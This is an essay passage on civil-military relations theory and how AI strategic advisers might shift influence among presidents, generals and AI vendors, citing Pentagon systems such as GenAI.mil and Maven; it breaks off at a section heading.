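# How AI strategic advisers would shift power among civilian leaders, generals and AI companies

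## Who advises on war, and where an AI adviser would fit

An AI strategic adviser is an AI system that proposes or assesses courses of action in war for senior leaders but does not command forces. It might compare three plans for reopening a blocked strait, estimate how many ships each would lose and how many weeks it would take, or propose an option the staff had not thought of. In democracies today, people do this work. Elected or appointed civilians have the final say on the use of force, a rule called civilian control. Senior officers give them professional military advice, meaning recommendations based on the officers' training and experience. This advice is influential because few presidents or ministers know enough about fuel, ammunition and flying hours to check it.

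If an AI can give the same kind of advice, some of that influence may shift, and opinions differ on where. It might go to the generals, who would have the best data and the staff to use it; to civilian leaders, who could get a second opinion without asking a general; or to the companies that build the systems. Another view is that little would change, because leaders would still need officers' judgment. Following the argument requires some older theory about soldiers and politicians, most of it American.

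### Huntington and objective control

In the United States, worries about civilian control of the military have mostly been about who shapes decisions, and seldom about a coup. *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (Feaver and Kohn 2021), which the National Defense University assigns to senior officers, describes the paradox that the country has always had civilian control yet has nearly always worried about it. Almost every secretary of defense since the late 1940s has taken office convinced that the military gained too much influence under the previous one. Kohn's test for an old democracy, quoted in *Agency Theory*, an article on civil-military relations in Africa, is whether civilians can "frame the alternatives and define the discussion, as well as make the final choice". A leader who chooses freely among options that someone else wrote meets only part of this test.

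Officers still learn the model of civilian control that the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under this model, which he called objective control, officers stay out of politics and in return decide operations and tactics, while civilians decide whom to fight, when, and with what budget. Huntington expected this bargain to keep the military politically weak but effective in war, because a professional officer corps would serve any legitimate government that respected its competence.

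Kohn objects that the bargain may keep officers out of politics but also leaves civilians with less control over military affairs. Huntington also wrongly predicted that the United States could not get through the Cold War without trading its liberal values for conservative ones. As Feaver later pointed out, the country grew more individualistic, widened civil rights and came through anyway. In practice, the border between the two spheres is also a problem, because officers tend to think of it as fixed and civilians do not. Feaver and Kohn write that, for civilians, it lies wherever civilian leaders put it on a given day, and it shifts with the political stakes, the president's interests and changes in technology. An AI adviser would be one such change in technology.

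### Cohen and the unequal dialogue

Eliot Cohen, a scholar of strategy, rejected the idea that some military decisions should be off limits to civilian leaders. For *Supreme Command* (2002), he studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion as war leaders and found that all four pestered their generals about details. A review in the Claremont Review of Books quoted Churchill as saying, "It is always right to probe." Cohen called the practice the "unequal dialogue," a frank debate between leaders and generals in which the civilian may probe and overrule at any point.

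Cohen says his four leaders coaxed, bullied and interrogated their generals but rarely issued orders in their place. He made this point in an email that Talking Points Memo, a political news site, published as a correction. In it he complained that he had been read as saying leaders should overrule their generals freely, which is how readers have often taken him. On his account, leaders influence their generals mostly by asking questions. A leader who cannot think of the awkward questions gets little from the right to ask them, which is one reason a tool that suggests them could matter.

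*The Unequal Professional Dialogue* (Connelly, 2010), a paper for the US Army's staff college, sets out Cohen's reasons why civilians should intervene in military decisions. War is political throughout, and politicians answer for its results. Generals also disagree among themselves, so somebody has to choose between them. And an officer's experience may come from a war unlike the current one. Connelly gives the example of Generals Westmoreland and Abrams, whose fighting in Europe in the 1940s did little to prepare them for Vietnam.

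Michael Desch, another political scientist, disagreed. In 2007, with the war in Iraq going badly, he called for a return to Huntington's division of labour, in which civilians defer to officers on tactics and operations, and officers submit completely to civilians on grand strategy and politics. He blamed the administration for much of the trouble in Iraq because it had ignored its generals. Feaver calls people who hold this view "professional supremacists", and counts himself, Cohen and Kohn among the "civilian supremacists". Connelly suspects that Feaver was teasing a little with these labels, and thinks Desch would reject his.

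The civilian side bases its case on Feaver's claim that civilians have "a right to be wrong". As Feaver and Kohn explain it, civilians hold authority because voters chose them and can remove them, not because they are wiser than officers, so even a bad decision is theirs to make if it is legal. It follows, importantly for an AI adviser, that a president is also entitled to hear workable options that fit his own purposes, including ones the generals think foolish, if only to see why they are foolish. Officers who leave out such options are making part of the president's decision themselves.

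Those who favour deference to officers can cite Anit Mukherjee's study of India, which Brooks describes in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*. Civil servants there run the military and often discount what officers tell them, and by Mukherjee's account, procurement, operations and defence planning have all suffered. Brooks still supports civilian control. She treats it as continuous oversight, of which giving orders is only a small part, and argues that civilians need military expertise of their own to do it. They have trouble getting that expertise because they have nothing comparable to the staff colleges that officers attend at set points in their careers.

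The best-known test case comes from Iraq. In late 2006 President George W. Bush decided on the "surge", an increase in American troops, after his main commanders had recommended against it. Drawing on published accounts and new interviews with the participants, Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, concluded that the episode vindicates neither camp. Had Bush deferred to his commanders, there would have been no surge. Had he simply overruled them, the generals might have revolted in public and destroyed domestic support for the plan. Bush worked between the two, and Feaver thinks this went better than either approach alone would have. This is only one case, and Feaver belongs to one of the camps, though his conclusion does not favor it.

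Distinguished officers advised Bush both for and against the surge, so it is hard to say which was the "best military advice", a phrase recent chairmen of the Joint Chiefs have been fond of. Feaver and Kohn report that civilians tend to hear the phrase as a threat that, if they reject the recommendation, they will read about it in the newspapers. They ask officers to speak up in private before the decision and not to go to the press. They also report that after a surprise abroad, civilians typically want several options and as much time as possible to choose, while officers want one clear choice early so that planning can start. When officers are slow to produce alternatives, it looks to civilians like stalling, even when the reason is that a staff needs weeks to write them.

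### Feaver's agency theory

Huntington relied on officers' professionalism to keep them obedient, and Cohen relied on persistent civilian leaders. Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) starts from what each side stands to gain. His agency theory, which borrows from the economics of employment, treats civilians as principals who hire, monitor and punish, and the military as their agent. The military is "working" when it does what civilians asked for and "shirking" when it does what it prefers instead.

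Officers who put in eighteen-hour days are still shirking, in this sense, if they are working towards their own goals. *Agency Theory* describes what Feaver counts as the civilians' wishes, including the wish to choose which decisions to keep and which to leave to officers. A staff that quietly settles a question the president wanted to settle has therefore shirked, even if its answer was a good one. Officers want honour, freedom from interference, and policies that use overwhelming force and do not waste lives.

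The relationship is difficult because of information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows things the other cannot easily check. *Agency Theory* compares it to the relationship between a car owner and a mechanic. The owner does not know what is wrong with the car, while the mechanic does and earns more from a bigger repair. Similarly, a general who dislikes a proposed mission can overstate the threat or the number of troops needed. The president may suspect this, but he would need another military expert to find out.

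The core of the theory fits into one inequality. Officers comply when

g < p × c

where g is what they gain by shirking, p is the chance that civilians detect it, and c is the penalty they expect if that happens. If officers and civilians want the same thing, g is close to zero and nobody needs to watch anybody. A strong sense of honour also lowers g, which is how Feaver finds room for Huntington's professionalism inside his own model.

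Unlike most economists who write about principals and agents, Feaver does not assume that punishment follows detection, because punishing a general also hurts the politician who does it. The expected penalty is therefore c = q × F, where F is the full penalty and q is the chance that civilians impose it once they know of the offence. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) looked for the conditions under which civilians do punish, and compared two officers whose insubordination is hardly in doubt. President Truman dismissed Douglas MacArthur for defying him over the Korean War, but Colin Powell stayed in his post after helping to defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

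An example with invented numbers shows how the officer's choice depends on p, the chance of detection. Suppose that an officer gains 3 by padding an estimate, that the full penalty is 20, and that civilians who catch the padding punish it half the time, so that c is 10. If the chance of detection is one in two, the expected penalty is 5, and the officer gives an honest figure. If the chance falls to one in four, the expected penalty is 2.5, which is less than the gain, so the officer pads the estimate. The officer behaves differently only because civilians are less able to check, since the officer's character and the full penalty are the same in both cases. An AI adviser would probably affect p more than anything else in the inequality, and it could raise or lower p depending on who has the adviser and what the other side can see.

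Civilians can raise p in several ways, which Feaver orders roughly from least to most intrusive. They can select officers carefully, rely on "fire alarms" (outsiders such as journalists, think tanks and rival services with their own reasons to report trouble), send "police patrols" (audits, hearings and compulsory reports), or take back decisions they had delegated. All of this takes time and goodwill. Feaver attributed the civil-military quarrels of the 1990s partly to the fact that monitoring took less of both, so civilians watched more closely. Meanwhile, officers expected less punishment and wanted things further from what civilians were asking for.

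Two limits of Feaver's theory bear on advice. First, he confines it to countries where the military accepts civilians' right to punish it, although *Agency Theory* argues that the theory is a useful benchmark even where coups are a real danger. Second, the theory is clearest when officers are carrying out orders. *Principled Agents*, an article that extends the theory, separates the advising phase from the execution phase and examines the bargaining between them. An AI strategic adviser belongs to the advising phase. Shirking is harder to catch there than in execution, where disobedience leaves traces, because a padded estimate looks much like a cautious one.

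### The American chain of advice

American law separates military advice from command. The U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* section (2024) makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the principal military adviser to the president, the defense secretary, the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. The other Joint Chiefs, a vice chairman and the heads of the services, are also military advisers. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Staff Structure* page, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, the officers who lead all American forces in a region or for a particular function. The chairman is the country's highest-ranking officer, but he commands nobody and may only pass on orders along that chain.

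This arrangement dates from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which gave the job of advising the president to the chairman personally instead of to the chiefs as a body. According to Stirling's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the president*, Congress created the chairman's post in 1949, and for decades its holder was little more than a first among equals with no staff of his own, while the services fought over turf. William Crowe, who became chairman in 1985, complained that he could reach forces in the field only through service commanders, who could bypass him through their own chiefs.

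Congress saw the danger in relying on one officer's advice and added a small safeguard. If another member of the Joint Chiefs submits a dissent, the chairman must present it at the same time as his own advice. He is also supposed to report the range of military opinion, though only "as he considers appropriate". Before confirming top officers, congressional committees make them promise under oath to give their personal professional opinion when Congress asks for it. Feaver and Kohn call this a tightrope, because the White House rarely likes hearing those opinions.

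The statute doesn't require a president to follow the chairman's advice or to consult only him. Early in Donald Trump's first term, a retired Marine general was secretary of defense, another was White House chief of staff, and a serving Army general was national security adviser. Feaver and Kohn think the president's main source of military advice in those months was almost certainly someone other than the chairman. A president can also replace the chairman, as Trump did in 2025. The chairman's legal title gives him a part in the discussions, but his influence depends on the president.

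The Joint Staff supports the chairman and does much of the analysis and drafting that produces options, though the combatant commanders have their own planning staffs, which write most of the detailed war plans. Another section of the U.S. Code puts the Joint Staff under the chairman's management, denies it any executive authority and forbids it to operate as a general staff over all the armed forces. It also caps the staff at 2,250 people in peacetime, of whom no more than 1,500 may be active-duty military, and generally limits officers to four consecutive years there. Congress wrote these limits to keep a permanent, powerful planning elite from forming around one general. But the cap applies only to people, so a chairman could stay under it while giving every officer on the staff a dozen AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

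### Three places for an AI adviser

The simplest place to put an AI adviser is inside the general's staff, either the Joint Staff or a combatant commander's headquarters. Officers would then choose the data, write the questions and read the answers first. The president would receive the general's advice rather than the AI's own analysis, and the general could soften or leave out a blunt AI assessment. Connelly recounts a similar case from a history of the Vietnam wars. In 1954, before the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, General René Cogny had come to doubt the operation, and his staff wrote a blunt analysis of its flaws. Cogny instead sent his superior a careful, equivocal memorandum. Connelly warns that such stories may not be true in every detail, but this kind of softening is common in large organizations.

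An AI adviser could also sit beside the civilian leader, with the staff of the National Security Council or in the office of the secretary of defense. Civilians could ask it whether 200,000 troops is a reasonable figure, or have it draft the option that the generals left out. In Cohen's terms, this is help with probing. In Feaver's, it is a police patrol that takes little effort, or the second mechanic. The law leaves room for it, since the chairman is the principal military adviser and not the only one. But figures on readiness, stocks and enemy positions come largely from the armed forces, and an adviser that has to check the military's advice against the military's own data will miss some things.

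A vendor, meaning a company that builds, hosts or maintains an AI system used by a government, could instead run one model for both the general's planners and the president's aides. The company would decide how to train the model and when to update it. In agency theory, the company would be another agent, hired by civilians under contract. Most of Feaver's penalties do not apply to it. Civilians can dismiss a general, force him to retire at a lower rank or put him before a court-martial, but they can put pressure on a company mainly through money, reputation and the threat of switching to a competitor. A company also knows a great deal about its own model that neither the general nor the president can easily check.

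Real systems will mix these arrangements. A model in a general's headquarters usually comes from a vendor, which may also sell to the White House. To see how any system affects power, it helps to ask who chooses its questions, who sees the answers first, and who can change it without telling the others.

### What the Pentagon uses in late 2026

The most widely used system is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Defense Department personnel access to commercial language models. In *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, Collins (2026) lists Google's Gemini for Government, OpenAI's ChatGPT and a version of xAI's model among its tools, and reports more than 1.2 million users as of April 2026. During the war with Iran, the department deployed 100,000 AI agents built on the platform to help with the extra work. Most of the uses Collins describes are office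 work, such as summarizing action items, searching policies and writing reports to Congress. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon official, recalled telling a short-handed team to write one such report with GenAI.mil and later being told it was their best in five years.

Office work of this kind bears on the balance of power. Congress uses compulsory reports, one of Feaver's police patrols, to find out what the military is doing, and AI now drafts some of them for the people Congress is watching. Gemini for Government also produces risk assessments to guide operational planning. This is closer to advice, because assessing risk is a large part of what a general does for a president. Collins does not describe senior leaders using Gemini that way.

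The Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir, is used nearer to the fighting, where it helps commanders find and rank targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Central Command, the combatant command for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven in the Iran war. The command used it to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign included 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

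In Huntington's scheme, choosing and ranking targets belongs to operations and tactics, which begin after somebody has decided to go to war, so it is mostly not strategic advice. A strategic adviser would have to deal with earlier questions, such as whether to strike at all, what goal to pursue, how the other side would respond and when to stop. But faster operations change the strategic options a general can offer. A president who is told that his forces can hit a thousand targets on the first day has different options from one who is told four hundred. Ranking targets also involves some judgment about what the war is for, since whether power stations rank above missile launchers depends on the aim.

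Maven sits partly with the general's staff and partly with the vendor. Officers at Central Command used it, Palantir supplied the platform and Anthropic supplied the model inside it. GenAI.mil is closer to a shared service, which a Pentagon office runs and several companies supply. The underlying models also change quickly. Kane and Chaudhry note that the department's January 2026 strategy calls for adopting frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of release. They add that on 1 May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the department raised the number of AI vendors it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that in November the department renamed the office behind Maven to follow a presidential order on terminology,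 and left its programmes as they were.

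## The view that AI would strengthen the generals

Civilian leaders can overrule a general partly because his advice is an opinion, and they can usually find another general who disagrees. In *The New Unequal Dialogue* (2020), Antulio Echevarria, a scholar of strategy at the US Army War College, asked what would happen if AI made a general's advice firmer than opinion. He concluded that the military could end up supreme in defence policy without anyone changing a law or disobeying an order, though he acknowledges that this is speculation.

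### From seasoned opinion to tested fact

Echevarria accepts Cohen's point that generals are often wrong about war. Experience improves their advice, but their advice is still opinion. In counterinsurgency, meaning war against guerrillas who live among civilians, some officers want to concentrate on the guerrillas and others on the population. A president who dislikes one group's advice can turn to the other.

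He expects "AI-enhanced analytics" to narrow disagreements like this one. This software searches war games, simulations and historical cases for patterns, and improves as it gets more data. He cites research which found that getting local people to share information about insurgents matters more than protecting them from the fighting. Such findings don't guarantee victory, but as they accumulate, the military would drop some of its myths and its advice would move closer to facts that others can verify.

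The software would only have to be right more often than people are, and consistently enough for the public to trust it. Echevarria's example is West Point's football team, which consults analytics on fourth down, a team's last chance to gain the yards it needs to keep the ball. The team succeeded on 85.7 percent of its fourth-down attempts in 2018 and 66.7 percent in 2019.

The rest of the argument is political. Americans tend to think highly of officers and poorly of politicians, so a president who rejects military advice starts at a disadvantage. If the general's advice is also backed by tested analysis and the war goes badly, everyone will know that the president ignored it. Echevarria warns politicians with the example of Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, the two most senior civilians at the Pentagon during the invasion of Iraq, who both eventually lost their positions. Leaders would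 gain little by contradicting the advice, so they would tacitly defer to it. They would keep the legal authority to overrule the generals but stop using it, which Echevarria calls "de facto" military supremacy.

Civilians would still have what Feaver calls the right to be wrong, but using it would be riskier. Suppose a president thinks his own plan is worth 4 points more to him than the general's, and that he would lose 10 points by overruling a general who then proved right. If generals are right in three out of ten such disputes, his expected loss is 3 points, less than the 4 he expects to gain, so he overrules the general. If analytics help generals to be right in six out of ten, his expected loss rises to 6 points and he defers. The general has not shirked, so the president would find nothing to punish by monitoring him more closely.

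Echevarria doesn't think professional ethics would restrain officers once they believed science supported them. He points to the "Revolt of the Admirals" in 1949 and the "Revolt of the Generals" in 2006, when officers tried to force the government to change defence policy. He is less sure the outcome would be bad, and suggests discussing whether military judgment should have some veto over policy.

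### Shinseki's estimate for Iraq

Echevarria first imagines adding AI analysis to a case from 25 February 2003, less than a month before the invasion of Iraq. A Senate committee asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how many troops the operation would take, and he said several hundred thousand. He cited the country's size and ethnic tensions (Giggenheim, 2003, *Occupying force in Iraq could be in hundreds of thousands*). Two days later Wolfowitz told Congress that the figure was "wildly off the mark" (Schmitt, 2003, *Pentagon Contradicts General on Iraq Occupation Force's Size*). According to the Center for Public Integrity, 148,000 troops were eventually assigned to secure the country.

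Echevarria thinks Shinseki's critics could dismiss him because his estimate rested on one man's experience. He writes that such advice, if backed by analytics, might be slightly wrong but seldom wildly so.

It is hard to say what the analytics would have found, because the precedents suggested very different troop levels for Iraq. *The Numbers Racket* (The American Interest, 2006) compares them. After the Second World War the United States had about 100 soldiers for every thousand Germans and five for every thousand Japanese, and both occupations succeeded. The German ratio would have put 2.6 million soldiers in Iraq, and the Japanese ratio 150,000. The Balkans in the 1990s suggested about 450,000. Afghanistan, which seemed to be going well in 2003 with less than one soldier per thousand people, suggested fewer than 30,000. Shinseki had served in the Balkans and reasoned from that experience,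 while Wolfowitz had just watched a small force bring down the Taliban.

Software could have produced all four figures in a second, but somebody would still have had to decide which country Iraq most resembled. A system that relied on expert opinion might well have supported Rumsfeld's position, because many of the experts who offered a figure in early 2003, including the Army's own history centre, estimated around 100,000 troops.

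The software might also have strengthened a general other than Shinseki, who ran the Army but had no part in planning the war. That was the job of General Tommy Franks at Central Command. Franks wanted a light, fast force and said the idea was his. The American Interest credits him with it, but Strother (2006) writes in *Post-Saddam Iraq* that Franks's first plan called for 385,000 troops and that Rumsfeld insisted on far fewer. Either way, a planning tool in 2003 would most likely have sat in Franks's headquarters and helped to refine the plan that Rumsfeld favoured.

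Central Command had already done some of the analysis. In 1999 its commander, General Anthony Zinni, held a series of war games called Desert Crossing. According to CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*, 70 military, diplomatic and intelligence officials took part, and they foresaw possible chaos even with an assumed force of 400,000. Before the invasion Zinni, by then retired, called his old headquarters to suggest reviewing the results, and the staff told him they had never heard of them. An AI system with access to the archive might have found the results, but only if somebody had wanted the answer enough to ask.

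The war didn't settle the argument. *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle* (Byman, 2008), which asks whether anyone could have avoided the insurgency, lists the shortage of troops among several mistakes that made Iraq's existing problems much worse. Rumsfeld conceded in a 2006 briefing that Shinseki had been right, but added, "There is no damned guidebook that says what the number ought to be," a remark published by the left-wing site AlterNet in *Rumsfeld Blames the Generals for Poor Pre-War Planning* (2008). Echevarria himself notes research that found Shinseki wrong, but says the important point is how badly wrong Shinseki's critics were.

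Echevarria's argument depends on software earning trust through its record, which is a serious problem because advice about large occupations is hard to test. West Point's football coaches learn within seconds whether a fourth-down decision worked, and they make many such decisions each season. But large occupations are rare and differ from one another in many ways, and experts still disagree years later about what a different number of troops would have done.

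### McChrystal's request for Afghanistan

The second case is closer to what Echevarria has in mind, because the general had numbers. In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander in Afghanistan, 60 days to assess the war. The *Commander's Initial Assessment* (2009), issued by ISAF, the NATO-led force McChrystal commanded, warned that the war could be lost without enough resources. McChrystal based his conclusions on a team's analysis and on his "personal experience and core beliefs". Echevarria recalls how much pressure the assessment put on President Obama, and asks readers to imagine that it had also carried the name of a respected analytics organization with a large database of past insurgencies.

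The assessment left out any troop figure. That came in a separate request, and Brand (2013), in *Resourcing General McChrystal's Counterinsurgency Campaign*, describes how a small team worked in secret to "show the math" behind it. The planners began with a ratio from the Army's counterinsurgency manual, 20 soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants, and a population of 24 million:

24,000,000 × 20 / 1,000 = 480,000

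About 200,000 were already there. Estimates of the population ran as high as 33 million, but the planners used the low figure, partly to avoid accusations of inflating the request. At 33 million, the same formula gives 660,000, which is 180,000 more than the low figure gives. That difference is more than four times the number of troops McChrystal finally asked for.

The team then rated each district by its importance and by the strength of the insurgency there, using a grid adapted from a risk form for Marine aviators. On this grid, a total force of 480,000 was low risk, 328,000 was medium and 235,000 was high. But Afghanistan could absorb only about one new American brigade every three months, and McChrystal had to show progress within 12 to 18 months. So he asked for four brigades and their support, about 43,000 troops. By the grid, an increase of around that size would still have left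 the campaign at high risk, but McChrystal and his planners judged the risk to be medium and presented it that way.

These choices are all defensible, and Brand reports them frankly, though he was McChrystal's command historian and clearly admires the work. The request depended on the lessons of past insurgencies, but also on a population estimate, the capacity of Afghan roads and bases, and a commander's judgment of risk. An AI system could have done the calculations faster, but it could also have made the choices behind them harder to see.

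The episode gives Echevarria's view some support. McChrystal's superiors in uniform hardly challenged the numbers, and all three options that Obama's advisers drew up involved more troops. When Vice President Biden pressed for the main alternative, a smaller campaign aimed at terrorists, the National Security Council asked McChrystal's own staff to study it, and they recommended against it. Yet Obama sent 30,000 troops, not 43,000, demanded that they arrive sooner, and announced that they would start coming home after 18 months. Biden was also disputing the strategy, and a calculation of troop numbers could not settle that dispute.

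Better software would not have fixed the data from the war either. In interviews the Washington Post published in 2019, Bob Crowley, an Army colonel who advised the headquarters in Kabul in 2013 and 2014, said people there altered every data point to make the war look better. Common Dreams' *Read Every Word* (2019) quotes an unnamed National Security Council official who said that officials had tried counting trained troops, violence and territory, and that none of these gave an accurate picture. The Congressional Research Service's *The Washington Post's "Afghanistan Papers" and U.S. Policy* cautions that much of this comes from interviewers' notes, which it could not verify, and that at least four of the people named dispute the views recorded in those notes. If the accounts are roughly right, an AI adviser working from such figures would have repeated the headquarters' optimism and made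 it look scientific.

### Advice that civilians cannot check

In Echevarria's account, generals gain influence because their advice gets better. Risa Brooks had earlier described how they could gain influence even if their advice did not improve, in *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations* (War on the Rocks, 2018). She expected senior officers to use AI systems as "strategic counselors" and thought the reasons behind the systems' output would be hard to explain, so members of Congress and political appointees would struggle to test arguments that relied on it. Appointees would need technical training to do their jobs, which would add another barrier for outsiders entering the defence establishment.

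All this widens the information asymmetry that Feaver's theory starts from. Brooks warned that civilians would have more reason to fear that officers were hiding behind the technology to get the policy they preferred. The chance of detection, p in Feaver's inequality, goes down. Suppose a general wants more ships than a mission needs. He runs the model twenty times with slightly different assumptions and shows the president only the run with the highest figure. An official who sees only that run has little to object to, because the output is genuine and every assumption is defensible. An inspector who could see the other nineteen runs would understand at once that the general had picked the highest.

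Honest officers would suffer from this too, because civilians could not easily tell them from dishonest ones. Brooks concluded that personal trust between civilians and officers would matter even more than it does now. She also worried about how AI would affect the work that belongs to the military profession, and that effect could weaken the generals' influence.

The same opacity might work against the generals. Brooks's example is the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, played a move so strange that its opponent, the champion Lee Sedol, left the room to think about it. AlphaGo won the game, which vindicated the move. A president who hears an equally strange recommendation about a war has to decide before anyone knows the result. Brooks wrote that he may discount the advice or look for a machine of his own. Echevarria expects leaders to defer to AI-backed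 advice, while Brooks thinks they may resist it. Researchers have since studied this disagreement in experiments.

### Rivals and blame

Echevarria acknowledges several of the obstacles to his own forecast. The American services have never been united, and he expects their quarrels to continue for a time and perhaps get much worse as they argue over which findings to accept. The dispute over troop numbers in Iraq was partly about doctrine, since the Army has generally preferred mass and firepower, while Franks and Rumsfeld wanted speed. If each camp had its own model, a president would still have to choose between experts.

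Civilians could also buy their own analytics. Echevarria predicts an arms race in which the two sides argue about whose analysis to trust and the company with the best record becomes an expensive third party to the argument. He doubts that this would reliably help the politicians. Still, a general would be much easier to overrule if civilians had competent analysis to set against his.

Officers would also run new risks. After a failed operation, Echevarria writes, the military might censure a commander for not following the course that the official analytics recommended, or dismiss one for following it when he should have known better. In either case, investigators could compare the general's actions with a record of what the machine recommended, which they often lack today. That raises p and works against the effect that Brooks feared, provided that civilians can get the record.

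### What has changed since 2020

Both articles predate today's language models. Echevarria was writing about narrow systems that find patterns in data, and he thought AI that surpasses humans was far off. General-purpose models can now draft a whole course of action and the case for it, which brings Brooks's strategic counselors much closer than they were in 2018. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the US Army has spent several years trying generative AI in planning events and command exercises, though they call its effect on human judgment unexplored. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, describes plans to put commercial models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified Pentagon networks.

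Her point about technical training looks weaker. AlphaGo could not explain its move, but a political appointee with no background in computing can ask a language model for its reasons in plain English and ask follow-up questions. However, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer, so an official could believe he had checked the advice when he had only heard a good argument for it.

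Echevarria's argument has a different problem. He expected trust to come from a record of good predictions, but at the pace the Pentagon now plans to adopt new models, the one that advised on one crisis will probably be gone before the next. Leaders might trust its successor anyway because of what such models do in other fields, but the generals would share that reputation with anyone else who used the same model. A White House aide can now put questions to much the same commercial models as a planner at Central Command, whereas in 2020 it was reasonable to assume that civilians would have to build or buy a special system to compete with the military's analysts. The planner still has better access to the military's data.

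## The view that AI would let civilian leaders go round the generals

The simplest reason to expect AI to shift influence towards civilians is that it would probably strengthen a White House aide's position more than a Central Command planner's, if both used much the same model. The planner already has a headquarters full of colleagues doing the same work, while the aide has far fewer, and they have other things to do.

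### A staff of the leader's own

The case for this view begins with generals' mistakes. In April 1961 President Kennedy went ahead with a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, which failed badly. He publicly took the blame, but according to Basha i Novosejt's *Civilian Control*, a chapter on the Pentagon of those years, he was privately furious with the CIA and the Joint Chiefs for flawed advice and a lack of candour. Maxwell Taylor, a former Army chief of staff whom Kennedy asked to investigate, harshly criticised the chiefs for not pointing out predictable weaknesses in the plan.

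Kennedy could have uncovered those weaknesses himself only if he had known what to ask. An AI adviser could suggest the kind of questions that Cohen's war leaders thought of themselves, such as how long the ammunition would last, what the force would do if the first air strikes failed, and which earlier landings had gone wrong in the same way.

Leaders also rely on generals for the list of options, and a missing option is hard to notice. The Washington Examiner's *Does Trump even need a Joint Chiefs chairman?* retells a story President Trump likes to tell about this. In Trump's telling, his generals had said that finishing off the Islamic State group would take two years. On a visit to Iraq in 2018 he met Dan Caine, then a deputy commander there. Caine told him it would take a week if American aircraft could attack from more bases. When Trump asked why nobody had mentioned this, Caine replied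 that Trump was the first person to ask. Trump made Caine chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 2025. The story comes from Trump himself and he tells it for laughs, so the details may be unreliable.

A president with an AI adviser could ask it for the options his staff had left out, without waiting for a chance meeting. He could then ask the generals why those options were missing. They might have a good reason, since a plan to win in a week may well be unrealistic, but they would have to explain it to the president himself.

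### A president's own model

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, expects presidents to get an adviser of this kind. The paper responds to the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who had imagined a "TrumpGPT", trained on the president's opinions, that civil servants across the government would consult before acting. That model would send the president's views down through the bureaucracy, but DiNapoli thinks the bigger change would come from sending information up to a single model in the Oval Office that helps the president decide.

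He gives two reasons why a president will want an AI adviser. Company chief executives already use AI as a "thought partner" to test their strategies, and federal agencies are under orders to adopt it. A president without one would fall behind both the executives and his own subordinates. This is a reasonable guess about demand, but "inevitable" may be too strong. The Washington Examiner describes Trump as averse to advice and fond of his own instincts, and a president who ignores his generals may also ignore an AI.

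In DiNapoli's design, the president would see one interface. Separate AI agents behind it would work on classified and unclassified data, divided by department (State, Defense, Treasury) or by task (briefings, legal analysis, looking for weaknesses in a plan). Keeping the agents apart would help stop one agent's mistake from spreading and make it easier to trace which agent had done what. DiNapoli imagines Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis listening to ExComm, his group of advisers, and then asking the model to assess the courses of action.

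The law would limit such a model less than one might expect. Most of the current rules on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not obey. DiNapoli finds three kinds of limit that would remain:

- The Fourth Amendment would stop the president from using the model for unlawful surveillance of Americans, and privacy law might restrict the data that the government could train it on.
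- The Presidential Records Act might require him to keep some of his questions and the model's answers. Congress could also refuse to fund a model that did not keep logs.
- The Constitution may forbid him to hand over his judgment. The Supreme Court and the Justice Department have both recognised that a president cannot delegate certain acts, but nobody knows whether routinely doing what a model recommends would count as delegation.

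The last limit may matter in practice. DiNapoli cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44 percent of senior executives said they would override a decision they had already planned because of what an AI told them, and another 38 percent said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them.

DiNapoli claims that the president would gain influence over the executive branch as a whole. He doesn't single out the generals, and he assumes that the model would add to the advice a president already gets. The generals would still lose some influence, because the president could compare their assessment with a second one. But the agent assigned to the Defense Department would presumably still work from the department's own data.

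### An AI adviser at the National Security Council

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, tested the idea in a workshop and reached a conclusion less welcome to civilian leaders. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes the workshop's invented crisis, in which China blockades Taiwan. Experts on technology and the region worked through it with a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain the likely consequences.

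The experts wanted to know how the assistant worked and why it made its recommendations before they would rely on it. They also wanted to weigh its proposals against the views of the people in the meeting. As a result, the AI became "just another voice". But one participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, and the authors worry that even experienced officials might hesitate to contradict it, especially when time is short.

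Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the agency that builds and owns the system to gain influence, because the system will reflect its developers' assumptions. The agencies with the most money will probably build the best systems. If the Defense Department is the one that does, an AI adviser in the White House could give Defense more influence in a crisis and leave the State Department and others with less.

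A civilian runs the Defense Department, so giving it more weight is not quite the same as giving the generals more weight. It would still disappoint a president who wanted advice from outside the Pentagon. Workshop participants discussed an imaginary system before today's models existed, so their views are evidence of what informed people expected, not of what an AI adviser does. Their point about ownership also applies to systems without AI, and the best example comes from inside the Pentagon.

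### McNamara's systems analysts

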